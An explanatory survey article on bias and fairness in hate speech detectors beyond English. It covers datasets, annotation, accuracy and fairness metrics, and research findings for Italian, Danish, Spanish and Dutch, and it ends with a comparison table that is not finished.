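# Bias and fairness in hate speech detection beyond English

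## What hate speech detectors do and what it means for one to be unfair

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation. A hate speech detector, or classifier, is a program that takes a post and returns a score or a label for how hateful it is. Social media companies use detectors to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and social scientists use them to estimate how much hatred different groups receive. Detectors learn from examples and make mistakes, and those mistakes can affect some people more than others. For example, a detector may flag harmless posts because they contain the word "gay", or it may pass a sentence about women that it would flag if the sentence were about Muslims.

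Most of what researchers know about such mistakes comes from English. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury, 2023) surveyed work on bias in language technology and found comparatively little on other languages. Methods made for English also don't always work in other languages. Many English tests swap one word for another, such as "man" for "woman", and compare the scores. In Spanish or Italian, the articles and adjectives around the word often have to change too, so the two sentences differ in more than one place.

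### How a detector is made

Building a hate speech detector starts with collecting posts, but hateful posts are rare. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. At 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about ten examples. Researchers therefore usually search for posts that contain particular words, and their choice of words affects what the detector learns. One early English collection was built from a list of seventeen search terms. Most of its "sexist" tweets were about a single Australian television show, and most of its "racist" tweets attacked Muslims. A detector trained on that collection would have almost no examples of racism against Black people to learn from.

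People then label the posts. These annotators may be the researchers themselves, activists, or crowdworkers whom a website pays by the task. Usually several annotators label each post, and they often disagree. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers whether a tweet could offend anyone. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 76% of the time, a kappa of 0.48 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). Developers train the detector on some of the labeled posts and test it on the rest, so a prejudice that the annotators share affects both the detector and its test.

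Developers can build a detector by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of a language by predicting words in large amounts of text. They continue its training on the labelled posts until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Alternatively, they can prompt a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with an instruction and perhaps a definition of hate speech. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) prompted four such models for a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a short rationale. Prompting requires labelled posts only for testing, not for training. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), some prompted models flag too little abuse and others too much, and each model errs in the same direction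 across datasets and prompts. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so companies tend to use small models for most posts and large ones for doubtful cases.

A hate speech detector usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

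The consequences then depend on what the platform does with the flagged posts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish unintended bias, a property of the program, from unfairness, an effect on people. Suppose a detector gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes everything above the threshold, people who want to write about being gay lose their comments. If it instead holds all comments for review and moderators start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other people's comments appear later. If the moderators publish the whole batch at once, the same bias may harm no author. A laboratory measurement of bias is therefore only partial evidence of harm.

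### Hate speech and offensive language

Offensive language is a wider category than hate speech and covers insults, profanity and other objectionable language, whether or not the speaker attacks a group. HateCheck is an English suite of functional tests, which are short hand-made sentences that each check one ability of a detector. It labels "You are human garbage" as non-hateful because the sentence attacks a person and no protected group. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, point out that what counts as hate speech varies with law, culture and language. The datasets they survey also use different label schemes. Some have only "hate" and "not hate", while others add a middle label for posts that are offensive but not hateful, or record a post's target and aggressiveness.

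When a dataset labels offensive posts separately from hate speech, the offensive posts can far outnumber the hate speech. Thomas Davidson and three co-authors released a dataset of 24,783 English tweets in 2017, with 19,190 labeled offensive, 1,430 labeled hate speech, and 4,163 labeled neither. Two years later, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on it. The classifier recognized offensive tweets well, but only 32% of the tweets it marked as hate speech had that label in the dataset.

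Large language models also mistake other offensive language for hate speech. Wang and Song found 26 HateCheck sentences that all four of their models got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, there would have been about three. Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse of an individual or of something other than a protected group, which the models labelled as hate speech. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports a similar effect. When asked whether comments were toxic, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced false positives on 3,122 of 4,264 comments that contained an explicit insult, slur or swear word, and on 1,080 of 13,605 that did not. Part of that gap comes from the question, since "toxic" is broader than the dataset's hate label.

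Communities differ in how they swear, tease and use old slurs among themselves. When a dataset or model treats offensive language as hate speech, it is unfair to communities whose everyday speech is rougher, because it wrongly labels more of what they say as hateful.

### The usual measures of accuracy

Accuracy, the share of all posts that a detector gets right, is a poor guide when hateful posts are rare. If 10% of posts are hateful, a program that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

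$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which stays low unless both are high. For macro F1, researchers compute this score once for the hateful class and once for the harmless class, and average the two with equal weight. The program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 on hateful posts and 0.95 on harmless ones (counting 0 for a precision it cannot have), so its macro F1 is about 0.47 in spite of its 90% accuracy.

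These measures all need a threshold, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC can make a detector look better than it is when hate is rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are hateful, a detector that catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones ranks posts well. But it flags 90 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones, so eleven out of twelve flagged posts are harmless. Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is lower when many flagged posts are harmless. A random detector scores about the share of posts that are hateful, here 0.01, so readers need to know that share to judge whether an average precision of 0.4 is good.

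None of these figures shows who bears the errors. The detector in which Dixon and colleagues found their bias had an AUC of 0.96 on ordinary comments. (They went on to build bias scores out of AUC itself, by comparing the scores of posts about one group with those of all the others.)

### Four questions about fairness

A detector can be fair in at least four senses, and being fair in one does not guarantee that it is fair in another.

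The most studied kind of unfairness concerns the group that a post mentions. A detector may miss more of the hatred against women than of the hatred against Black people, which leaves women less protected. It may also flag harmless posts about some groups more often than others, and since people often write about their own group, this can silence the people the detector should protect. Researchers can test for both problems with text alone, either by collecting posts that contain an identity term (a word that names a group, such as "woman" or "Moroccan") or by writing sentences and swapping the term. Counterfactual fairness concerns this kind of unfairness and requires the decision to stay the same when only the group named in a sentence changes.

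A detector can also make more mistakes on posts by some authors than by others, for instance by flagging harmless posts by women more often than those by men. Researchers can check this only if they know who wrote the posts, and platforms and datasets rarely provide that information. Dixon and colleagues gave this as a reason for working with the content of comments.

A related but separate problem is that a detector trained on posts from one country or dialect may misjudge posts from another. The Spanish verb "coger", for example, is an everyday word for "take" in Spain and a vulgar word for sex in much of Latin America. Researchers often use dialect as a proxy for the author's ethnicity, but many African Americans do not write in African American English, and some people who write in it are not African American. One of Sap and colleagues' detectors called tweets in the dialect offensive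 more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. When they compared authors by self-reported race, the ratio was about 1.5.

A detector can also be unfair across languages. If a company's detector catches most hateful posts in English but only half of them in Danish, Danish speakers get worse service from the same platform. Ramesh and colleagues count such gaps among the harms of unfair technology. The gaps are hard to measure because test sets in two languages seldom contain equally difficult posts, and their makers may have defined hate speech differently. A lower macro F1 in Danish therefore doesn't by itself prove that the detector works less well in Danish.

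### Two fairness measures, worked through

This research often uses two measures. The definitions here follow Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the makers of a software package for measuring fairness. In the notation used here, $h = 1$ means the detector flags a post, $Y = 1$ means the post is hateful, and $A = a$ means the post belongs to group $a$, for example because it mentions that group.

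The demographic parity difference compares how often the detector flags each group's posts, right or wrong. It is the highest flagging rate minus the lowest:

$$\text{DPD} = \max_a P(h=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(h=1 \mid A=a)$$

The equalized odds difference compares errors. It needs the true positive rate of each group (TPR, the same thing as recall, or one minus the false negative rate) and the false positive rate (FPR, the share of harmless posts that the detector wrongly flags). For each of the two rates, take the gap between the highest and the lowest group, and then keep the larger gap:

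$$\text{EOD} = \max\left(\max_a \text{TPR}_a - \min_a \text{TPR}_a,\ \ \max_a \text{FPR}_a - \min_a \text{FPR}_a\right)$$

Both differences are 0 in the ideal case. Now suppose that 1,000 posts mention group A and another 1,000 mention group B, and that 100 in each thousand are hateful. The detector does this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
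| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 10 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Flagging rate | 7% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 5% |

The detector is equally accurate for both groups, with 50 errors about each, but it makes different kinds of errors. It leaves 40 hateful posts about group A online and five about group B, and it wrongly flags ten harmless posts about group A and 45 about group B. The demographic parity difference is 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.07. The gap in true positive rates is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and the gap in false positive rates is about 0.04, so the equalized odds difference is 0.35.

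The detector misses 35 more hateful posts for A and wrongly flags 35 more harmless posts for B, so the two gaps are equal in numbers of posts. They look so different as rates only because there are nine times as many harmless posts as hateful ones. Hate is even rarer on a real platform, where a gap of two or three points in the false positive rate can affect far more people than a large gap in recall. The equalized odds difference will report only the recall gap, so it is safer to look at both rates.

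A different weakness of demographic parity is that it doesn't depend on whether the flags are correct. If the detector caught 20 hateful posts about group B and wrongly flagged 50 harmless ones, it would flag 70 posts about each group, and the parity difference would be a perfect 0. If 300 of the posts about B and 100 of those about A were hateful, a detector that made no errors would have a parity difference of 0.20. The second case matters because some groups attract more hate speech than others. The toxicity experiment in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 large language models by their parity gap on 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention white people, on the grounds that a fair model should call equally many toxic in each set, which is true only if both sets contain the same number of toxic comments.

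Equalized odds avoids this problem by relying on the labels, so it can be no better than they are. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the same tweets under three sets of instructions. Workers whose instructions mentioned neither dialect nor race answered that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% when the instructions named the tweet's dialect, and 30.1% when they asked workers to think of the author's likely race. A detector that copied the first set of labels could have an equalized odds difference of 0 and still be unfair to the people who wrote the tweets.

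### What the first English studies found

Early research on bias in hate speech detection, published in 2018 and 2019, studied English text. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, reported that early detectors trained on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the detectors had learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. Adding 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected words reduced the spread of false positive rates across identity terms by more than a quarter and left overall AUC practically unchanged. A year later, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of English tweets and ran them on tweets by people whose language resembled that of Black or white neighbourhoods in the United States.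 In nearly every comparison, the classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection flagged 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 1.9% of white-aligned tweets, and 17.3% against 6.5% as offensive. The tweets had not been labelled, so the study could not measure how many of these flags were wrong, and some gaps shrank or reversed among tweets that shared a particular slur. Sap and colleagues used labelled tweets and could measure errors, which makes their result stronger evidence of bias. Their classifier wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, although its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%).

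Later work has tested large language models with tighter controls. Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck sentences that exist in identical form for seven groups, so that only the group's name varies. All four of their models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) above 0.95, and the false positive gaps that earlier work found mostly disappeared. Before this control, one model had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but eight of those thirteen errors were reclaimed slurs, which the suite tests only for some groups. Two models still missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and their explanations tended to treat the missed sentences as personal dislike. The sentences were short and artificial, and all four models came from Chinese developers,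 so the sizes of these gaps may not hold elsewhere. Recent evidence on dialect is less direct. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that all ten language models in its test associated African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a possible roommate, but this is a finding about attitudes, and it is unclear whether it carries over to flagging.

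Wang and Song tried to reduce the gaps between groups by adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics, but the gap for women changed by no more than the margin of error. It does not list immigrants, and adding it made one model miss hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. That model's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

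## Detection research in Italian, Danish, Spanish and Dutch

The English studies could look for bias because others had already labelled tens of thousands of posts. In Italian, Danish, Spanish and Dutch, researchers first had to build labelled datasets, which took most of their effort from about 2016. Many of these datasets are still in use, but most of the published scores come from models several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what a current large language model can do.

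The scores are also hard to compare between languages because the definitions differ. For example, the main Italian tweet collection covers hatred of three particular groups, while in the main Danish collection any swear word makes a comment offensive.

### Italian

*Hate me, hate me not*, published by Fabio Del Vigna and four colleagues in 2017, presented one of the first Italian collections of comments labelled for hate speech. The researchers took 17,567 comments from 99 posts on public Facebook pages where they expected to find hatred. Five students labelled comments as no hate, weak hate or strong hate, and noted the kind of hatred, such as religious, racial or political. The students agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict. The researchers then trained a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two sets of examples) and an LSTM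 (a neural network that reads a text word by word). On comments where most of the students agreed, both could tell hate from no hate about 80% of the time. That figure excludes the comments that people found hard to label and combines all the kinds of hatred.

A year later Manuela Sanguinetti and colleagues released a corpus of about 6,000 tweets on immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Annotators marked whether each tweet was hate speech and, separately, whether it was aggressive, offensive, ironic or based on a stereotype. The researchers collected the tweets by searching for words that name the three groups, so the harmless tweets mention those groups too. This should make a detector less likely to treat the word "Roma" by itself as a sign of hatred, but it does not help with groups outside the search.

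Both collections were used in HaSpeeDe, a shared task (a public competition in which teams build systems on the same data) that ran in 2018 at EVALITA, the Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. The organisers provided 4,000 Facebook comments and 4,000 tweets. The best system reached a macro F1 of 0.83 on Facebook and 0.80 on Twitter. When teams had to train on one platform and test on the other, the best scores fell to 0.70 on Facebook and 0.65 on Twitter. The change of platform alone can't explain the drop, because the content also differs: the Facebook comments contain many kinds of hatred, while the tweets concern three groups.

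The second edition, in 2020, added a stereotype task and a test on newspaper headlines. The best macro F1 for hate speech was 0.81 on tweets and 0.77 on headlines. A third edition in 2023 shifted to political and religious hatred. Evalita-LLM, a 2025 benchmark for large language models in Italian, reuses the 2020 data in its hate speech task.

HaSpeeDe ranked its teams by macro F1, so a team could have won while missing most of the hatred against Roma if it did well on immigrants and Muslims. Other Italian work did measure bias, notably the AMI 2020 shared task on misogyny, which scored systems on sentences with words for women. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights also built offensive speech detectors in English, German and Italian for a 2022 report. According to *Hate speech lost in translation*, a summary of the report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the agency compared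 three models with the judgement of human reviewers and examined false positive and false negative rates for posts with identity terms such as "Muslim" and "queer". This is much closer to a fairness test than the HaSpeeDe rankings are.

### Danish

Sigurbergsson and Derczynski (2020) introduced DKHATE, the first Danish collection, in *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*. Few Danes use Twitter, so they copied 800 comments by hand from the Facebook page of the tabloid Ekstra Bladet and took 2,800 from two Danish forums on Reddit. They also asked Reddit users to suggest offensive, sexist and racist words, but a search with the resulting 113 terms supplied only 232 of the 3,600 comments. They chose the rest of the Reddit comments at random, so DKHATE depends less on search terms than most collections do.

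Each comment is labelled as offensive or not. Offensive comments are also labelled as targeted or untargeted, and targeted ones by whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. There is no label for hate speech. The closest is the group label, which 121 comments have and which covers political parties as well as ethnicity, gender and religion.

Two annotators labelled the first 100 comments and disagreed so much that Sigurbergsson and Derczynski tightened the rules. Annotators now had to label any comment containing profanity as offensive and ignore context outside the comment. Under these rules, a complaint that a woman can't work out how to "boil fucking pasta" is offensive. The comment "Do they need to be helped home, no they need to be sent home" is not, because it names no group and contains no swear word, although many Danish readers would take it to be about immigrants.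 A detector that learned these rules perfectly would get a perfect score on data labelled this way, but it would not flag the second comment.

The best detector of offensive comments was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a text such as its words. It reached a macro F1 of 0.70, ahead of three neural networks at 0.63 to 0.68. Other models scored 0.73 at telling targeted from untargeted comments and 0.63 at naming the type of target. Those two scores are based on few examples, because the test set contained only 89 offensive comments. Of these, 47 were targeted, and only six of the 47 belonged to the "other" type. The models for these two tasks also received only comments that people had already labelled as offensive, or as targeted, so their scores don't include errors from earlier steps.

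### What a macro F1 of 0.70 leaves out

The published recall figures and test set size are enough to calculate how many comments the best Danish detector got right and wrong.

| | Flagged as offensive | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 89 offensive comments | 45 | 44 |
| 632 harmless comments | 55 | 577 |

The detector's F1 score is 0.48 for offensive comments and 0.92 for harmless ones, an average of 0.70. It misses half of the offensive comments, and more than half of the comments it flags are harmless. It classifies 622 of the 721 comments correctly, ten fewer than a program that never flags anything.

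Sigurbergsson and Derczynski examined the detector's errors and found that it had come to associate the word *svensken* ("the Swedes") with offensive language. Insults against Swedes were common in the training data, and the detector wrongly flagged "quite a few" comments that contained the word. Dixon and colleagues had found the same mechanism in English with the word "gay", which refers to a more vulnerable group.

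They did not count these errors, and the count cannot be worked out from macro F1. Suppose 40 of the 632 harmless comments mention Swedes. If the detector treated them like any other comment, it would wrongly flag three or four. If it wrongly flagged 20, the false positive rate would be 50% for comments that mention Swedes and about 6% for the other harmless comments. With 55 false positives in total, the table and the macro F1 score would be the same in both cases.

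The table also does not show which groups the 44 missed comments attack. Only 23 comments in the test set target a group. If five of them were about women and five about Muslims, one comment would change either group's miss rate by 20 percentage points. A breakdown by group would have needed a larger test set or sentences written for the purpose.

### Later Danish models

*Annotating Online Misogyny* (Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski, 2021) introduces Bajer, a second Danish collection, with posts from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit sorted into detailed categories of misogyny. Jensen (2021), in a university news article with the same title, reports that it was the first Danish dataset on the subject and that the team spent ten months on it. Zeinert and colleagues list bias mitigation among the difficulties of building such a resource, along with gathering and labelling the posts. A corpus about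 one group can help a detector find more hatred of women, but researchers can't use it to tell whether women get better or worse protection than other groups.

Several Danish detectors are free to download. DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection*, a page in the documentation of a Danish software library, compares four of them on the DKHATE test set:

| Model | Training data | F1, offensive | F1, harmless | Macro F1 |
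|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Offensive | DKHATE | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| ELECTRA Offensive | Facebook comments | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| BERT HateSpeech | Facebook comments | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| A&ttack | Facebook comments | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

BERT and ELECTRA are types of pre-trained language model. The first model in the table has an advantage because its training comments were collected and labelled by the same people, under the same rules, as the test comments. A&ttack, by the Danish firm Analyse & Tal, detects verbal attacks and had a macro F1 of 0.83 on a held-out part of its own Facebook data. Swearing about pasta attacks nobody, so A&ttack should not flag it, but on DKHATE that is scored as an error. At least part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 comes from this difference in definition.

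BERT HateSpeech, which the Alexandra Institute developed with the public broadcaster Danmarks Radio, also sorts comments into four categories: special attention, personal attacks, language use, and spam and content. None of these categories identifies a targeted group, so a moderator can learn from the model that a comment is a personal attack, but not whether it attacks someone for being Muslim or gay.

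Analyse & Tal's *A og ttack25* describes a newer version of A&ttack, fine-tuned on about 29,000 items from Facebook. The underlying model was trained on text in Danish, Swedish, Norwegian and Icelandic, with a little Faroese. TrygFonden's *Angreb og had i den offentlige debat* (2025), a report on attacks and hatred in public debate, covers 73 million Danish Facebook posts and comments from March 2021 to June 2024. A report on this scale has to rely on detectors. If a detector too readily flags comments that name certain groups, those groups will seem to attract more hatred than they do, and the detector's average error won't reveal the problem.

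### Fairness in Danish name recognition

Danish researchers have measured fairness by gender and ethnicity in name recognition software rather than in hate speech detectors. This software marks the people, places and organisations in a text. Historians and other scholars use it to search large archives, and a person whose name it misses may not appear in the results.

Lassen, Almasi and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting intersectionality in NER models*, tested eleven Danish models. They took Danish sentences in which annotators had already marked the names and replaced each person's name with one drawn at random from a list. One list held common Danish names, and another held Muslim names used in Denmark, to represent ethnic minorities. They split both lists by gender and added a list of unisex names. Each model ran 20 times per list so that the result would not depend on a single draw. Since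 only the names changed, any lower score had to be due to them.

Swapping men's and women's names made no significant difference within the majority, except in Polyglot, the oldest model. Minority names lowered the scores of nearly all the models, by very different amounts:

| Model | F1, majority names | F1, minority men | F1, minority women |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScandiNER | 89.1 | 88.4 | 88.3 |
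| DaCy large | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| spaCy medium | 78.2 | 66.7 | 61.0 |
| Polyglot | 64.9 | 42.1 | 39.5 |

DaCy large's results show why it matters to consider gender and ethnicity together. Its score for minority names as a whole did not differ significantly from the baseline, but its score for minority women's names did, by a small margin of 0.7 points.

*Epistemic consequences of unfair tools*, a follow-up article by Lassen, Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues (2024), tested the models more strictly, using two fairness criteria. Calibration within groups means that a given confidence score is equally trustworthy for every group. Balance for the positive class means that real names get the same average score in every group. Only two of ten models met the criteria, and *New study*, an Aarhus University news item about the article, identifies them as DaCy large and ScandiNER. ScandiNER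 had shown a small but statistically significant gap in the 2023 test, so whether a model counts as fair can depend on the measure.

The news item also suggests that training models for small languages may reduce unfairness, because the two fair models were trained only on Danish or closely related languages. That is doubtful for DaCy large, which the 2023 paper describes as built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. It was later trained on Danish, but most of its language training came from a much wider mix of languages. The two fair models were also the two most accurate, so their quality may explain the result just as well as their training languages.

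No published study appears to have done the same for a Danish hate speech detector, though the method would be easy to apply. A researcher could take the harmless DKHATE comments that mention Swedes, replace the Swedes with Norwegians, Somalis or Muslims, and count how many comments the detector flags for each group.

### Spanish

The best-known Spanish hate speech dataset comes from HatEval, a shared task that Valerio Basile and colleagues organised in 2019. HatEval contains 6,600 Spanish and 13,000 English tweets about immigrants and women. Crowdworkers and two experts labelled each tweet as hateful or not. For hateful tweets, they also labelled whether the author was aggressive and whether the target was an individual or a group.

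The best Spanish systems had a macro F1 of 0.73, only slightly above the 0.70 of the organisers' baseline, a simple support vector machine. In English, the best score was 0.65 and the same baseline reached only 0.45. The English test tweets differed more from the training tweets, so the higher Spanish scores do not show that hatred is easier to detect in Spanish.

HatEval covers only two groups, immigrants and women, but its official ranking pooled them. The released labels don't identify which group a tweet is about either, so anyone who wants to compare the two has to sort the tweets again, for instance by the words they contain.

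Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues returned to these tweets in 2021, in *Comparing pre-trained language models for Spanish hate speech detection*, and added HaterNet, a set of 6,000 Spanish tweets. They compared older neural networks with two multilingual language models and with BETO, a version of BERT trained only on Spanish text. BETO did best on both collections. They measured accuracy, so the results don't show whether a Spanish-only model also treats groups more equally.

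EXIST, a yearly shared task on sexism in Spanish and English, began in 2021 with about 11,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. The best system that year classified about 78% of posts correctly across the two languages. EXIST uses an unusually wide definition, which covers posts that describe a sexist situation or criticise sexist behaviour as well as posts that are sexist themselves. A woman's post about being harassed at work therefore gets the same first label as a sexist post. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to find every conversation about sexism, but a platform that deleted posts based on that label would remove hers too. In 2023 the organisers added a task that separates sexist posts from those that report or condemn sexism.

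In the same year, EXIST changed how it handles disagreement among annotators. Six people, chosen to balance men and women and three age groups, label each tweet, and teams can have their systems predict the spread of the answers instead of a single label. Researchers can then check whether a detector's predictions are closer to the men's labels or the women's. The ranking still scores systems on how well they match the labels and does not compare error rates between groups. EXIST added memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025.

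*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) compares several kinds of model on English, Spanish and Urdu tweets, both separately and combined. Large language models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest macro F1 scores. The paper's error analysis groups mistakes by how the hatred is worded, and sarcasm was a recurring problem. For example, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a smaller model labelled "Keep up the good work, losers" as not hateful. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old model by 2025, so current ones may well do better.

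### Dutch

Dutch research started with word lists. For *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media* (2016), Tulkens, Hilte and colleagues collected comments from the Facebook pages of two Belgian organisations, one anti-Islamic and one right-wing. Their annotators labelled 924 of the 5,424 usable training comments as racist.

The researchers picked out words connected with racism and grouped them into categories such as religion, nationality, crime and disease. They split several categories into insults and neutral words such as *Marokkaan* ("Moroccan") and *zwart* ("black"). For each comment, the program computed the share of words in each category, and a support vector machine learned from those shares. The best version had an F1 of 0.46 on racist comments. It found 43% of them, and about half of the comments it flagged were not racist.

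Tulkens and colleagues deliberately included neutral identity terms, reasoning that people who often mention skin colour or nationality may be drawing a line between "us" and "them". They acknowledged a drawback: the program would classify a sentence about a brother who hated "the North African brown rice and lentils" as racist. They added that the problem was smaller on their own data, where words like "African" did tend to appear in racist comments. It would be larger on an ordinary Facebook page.

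Two of their annotators were from northern Belgium, and a third, from the southern Netherlands, often disagreed with them. One cause was the word *zwartzak* (literally "black sack"), which the Dutch annotator took for an insult based on skin colour. In Flemish, it is slang for someone who collaborated with the German occupiers in the Second World War.

The main Dutch collection today is the Dutch Abusive Language Corpus. Caselli, Schelhaas and colleagues (2021) released the first version, with 8,156 tweets, in *DALC*. They reported a macro F1 of 0.75 for telling abusive tweets from the rest and 0.49 for identifying the type of target. They also documented the tweets' sources more openly than is usual. Some tweets came from periods of public argument, such as the days around the 2015 Paris attacks and the 2018 arrival of Sinterklaas, when the country was quarrelling over the blackface character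 Zwarte Piet. Others came from two regions with high unemployment, and some from the 15 users who most often used any of 67 swear words and slurs.

The researchers filtered tweets for likely candidates using existing dictionaries, including HADES, the racism dictionary by Tulkens and colleagues. The selection of tweets for the corpus therefore depended partly on a word list that contains neutral names for groups. Half of the keyword sample was random, which should have weakened this effect, but nobody seems to have measured it.

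The documentation also describes the ten annotators who worked on the first two versions, all students or graduates of information science aged 20 to 24. All were white and nine were men. A different group might have judged remarks about women or Black people differently, though this doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The size of any difference can't be measured from the corpus.

*Zo Grof!* (Ruitenbeek, Zwart and colleagues, 2022) extended the corpus to 11,292 tweets and added a label for offensive language. It labels 3,783 tweets as offensive and 2,097 as abusive, a label that requires a human target. Only 715 of the abusive tweets target a group. The best model, RobBERT, which was pretrained on Dutch web text, reached a macro F1 of 0.83 for offensive language. The training and test tweets shared no authors or topics, so the model could not score well just by recognising a few prolific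 users.

Ruitenbeek and colleagues read the 179 errors that RobBERT made on a separate part of the data and attributed 48.6% of them to bias. Most of these were harmless tweets that the model had flagged and that contained identity terms such as "gay", religious terms, or the names of parties and politicians. The rest were offensive tweets that it had missed because they relied on stereotypes or hints. Based on the percentages, about 53 of the model's 78 false alarms involved identity, religious or political terms, which is the most direct sign of unintended bias in the older Dutch work. The analysis doesn't measure fairness, because it doesn't report how many harmless tweets with the same terms the model handled correctly, or separate terms for gay people from names of politicians.

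Tests with purpose-made sentences showed that an ordinary test set can make a model look much better than it is. Caselli and van der Veen (2023), in *Benchmarking Offensive and Abusive Language in Dutch Tweets*, trained models on the extended corpus using BERTje, another Dutch language model. On the usual test set, the models scored a macro F1 of 79.9 (out of 100) for offensive language and 72.2 for abusive language. The offensive language model still reached 73.6 on new tweets about politicians. But on HateCheck-NL, a Dutch version of the HateCheck suite with 3,835 sentences, the two models got only 61.4% and 60.2% right, less than the 68.8% they would have got by labelling every sentence as hateful.

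Most of the errors were on harmless sentences, including reclaimed slurs, swearing that attacks nobody, and quotations of hate speech by people who condemn it. Some of these errors follow from the training labels, since a model trained to detect offensive language should flag a swear word. The model for abusive language did better on the harmless sentences, as expected given its narrower definition.

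Caselli and van der Veen retrained the offensive language model on a smaller set of 2,272 tweets, half of them offensive, chosen because the model had been least certain about them. Overall accuracy on HateCheck-NL rose from 61.4% to 64.5%, but the new model classified only 28.8% of the harmless sentences correctly. More than two thirds of the test sentences are hateful, so overall accuracy can favour a model that flags almost everything, including most of the harmless sentences.

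Most of the hateful test types repeat 20 sentence patterns for each of seven groups, so the results could be compared between groups. Caselli and van der Veen instead discuss their results by sentence type.

More recent Dutch work has turned to bias. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) swaps the groups named in Dutch posts and measures how detectors respond. Two other projects test the language models developers use to build detectors. In *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, Strazda and Spanakis (2025) found substantial bias in both BERTje and RobBERT, though less in Dutch models overall than in English and French ones. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) uses 42,906 pairs of Dutch sentences, one with a stereotype about queer people and one without, to test which a model rates as more probable. A survey of 43 queer Dutch participants confirmed 145 of the 171 stereotypes behind the pairs.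 The average across all models was close to the neutral score of 50%, but some models rated the stereotype as more probable up to 97% of the time for transgender identities and only 6% of the time for pairs about gay people. Bias in a language model may not survive fine-tuning, so neither project shows that a Dutch hate speech detector treats these groups unequally, but both give good reason to check.

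### The four languages side by side

The scores in this table come from different tasks and definitions and do not rank the languages.

| Language | Main collections | Headline macro F1 | Fairness measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Facebook comments (2017); tweets on immigrants, Muslims and Roma (2018); HaSpeeDe | 0.83 on Facebook and 0.80 on Twitter (2018); 0.81 on tweets (2020) | None in the HaSpeeDe ranking; AMI 2020 and the EU agency tested identity terms |
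| Danish | DKHATE, 3,600 comments; Bajer, on misogyny | 0.70 for offensive language (2020); 0.79 for a later BERT model | By gender and ethnicity for name recognition; apparently none for hate speech |
| Spanish | HatEval, 6,600 tweets; HaterNet, 6,000 tweets; EXIST, on sexism | 0.73 on HatEval (2019) | None in the HatEval or EXIST rankings; EXIST records annotators' gender and age |
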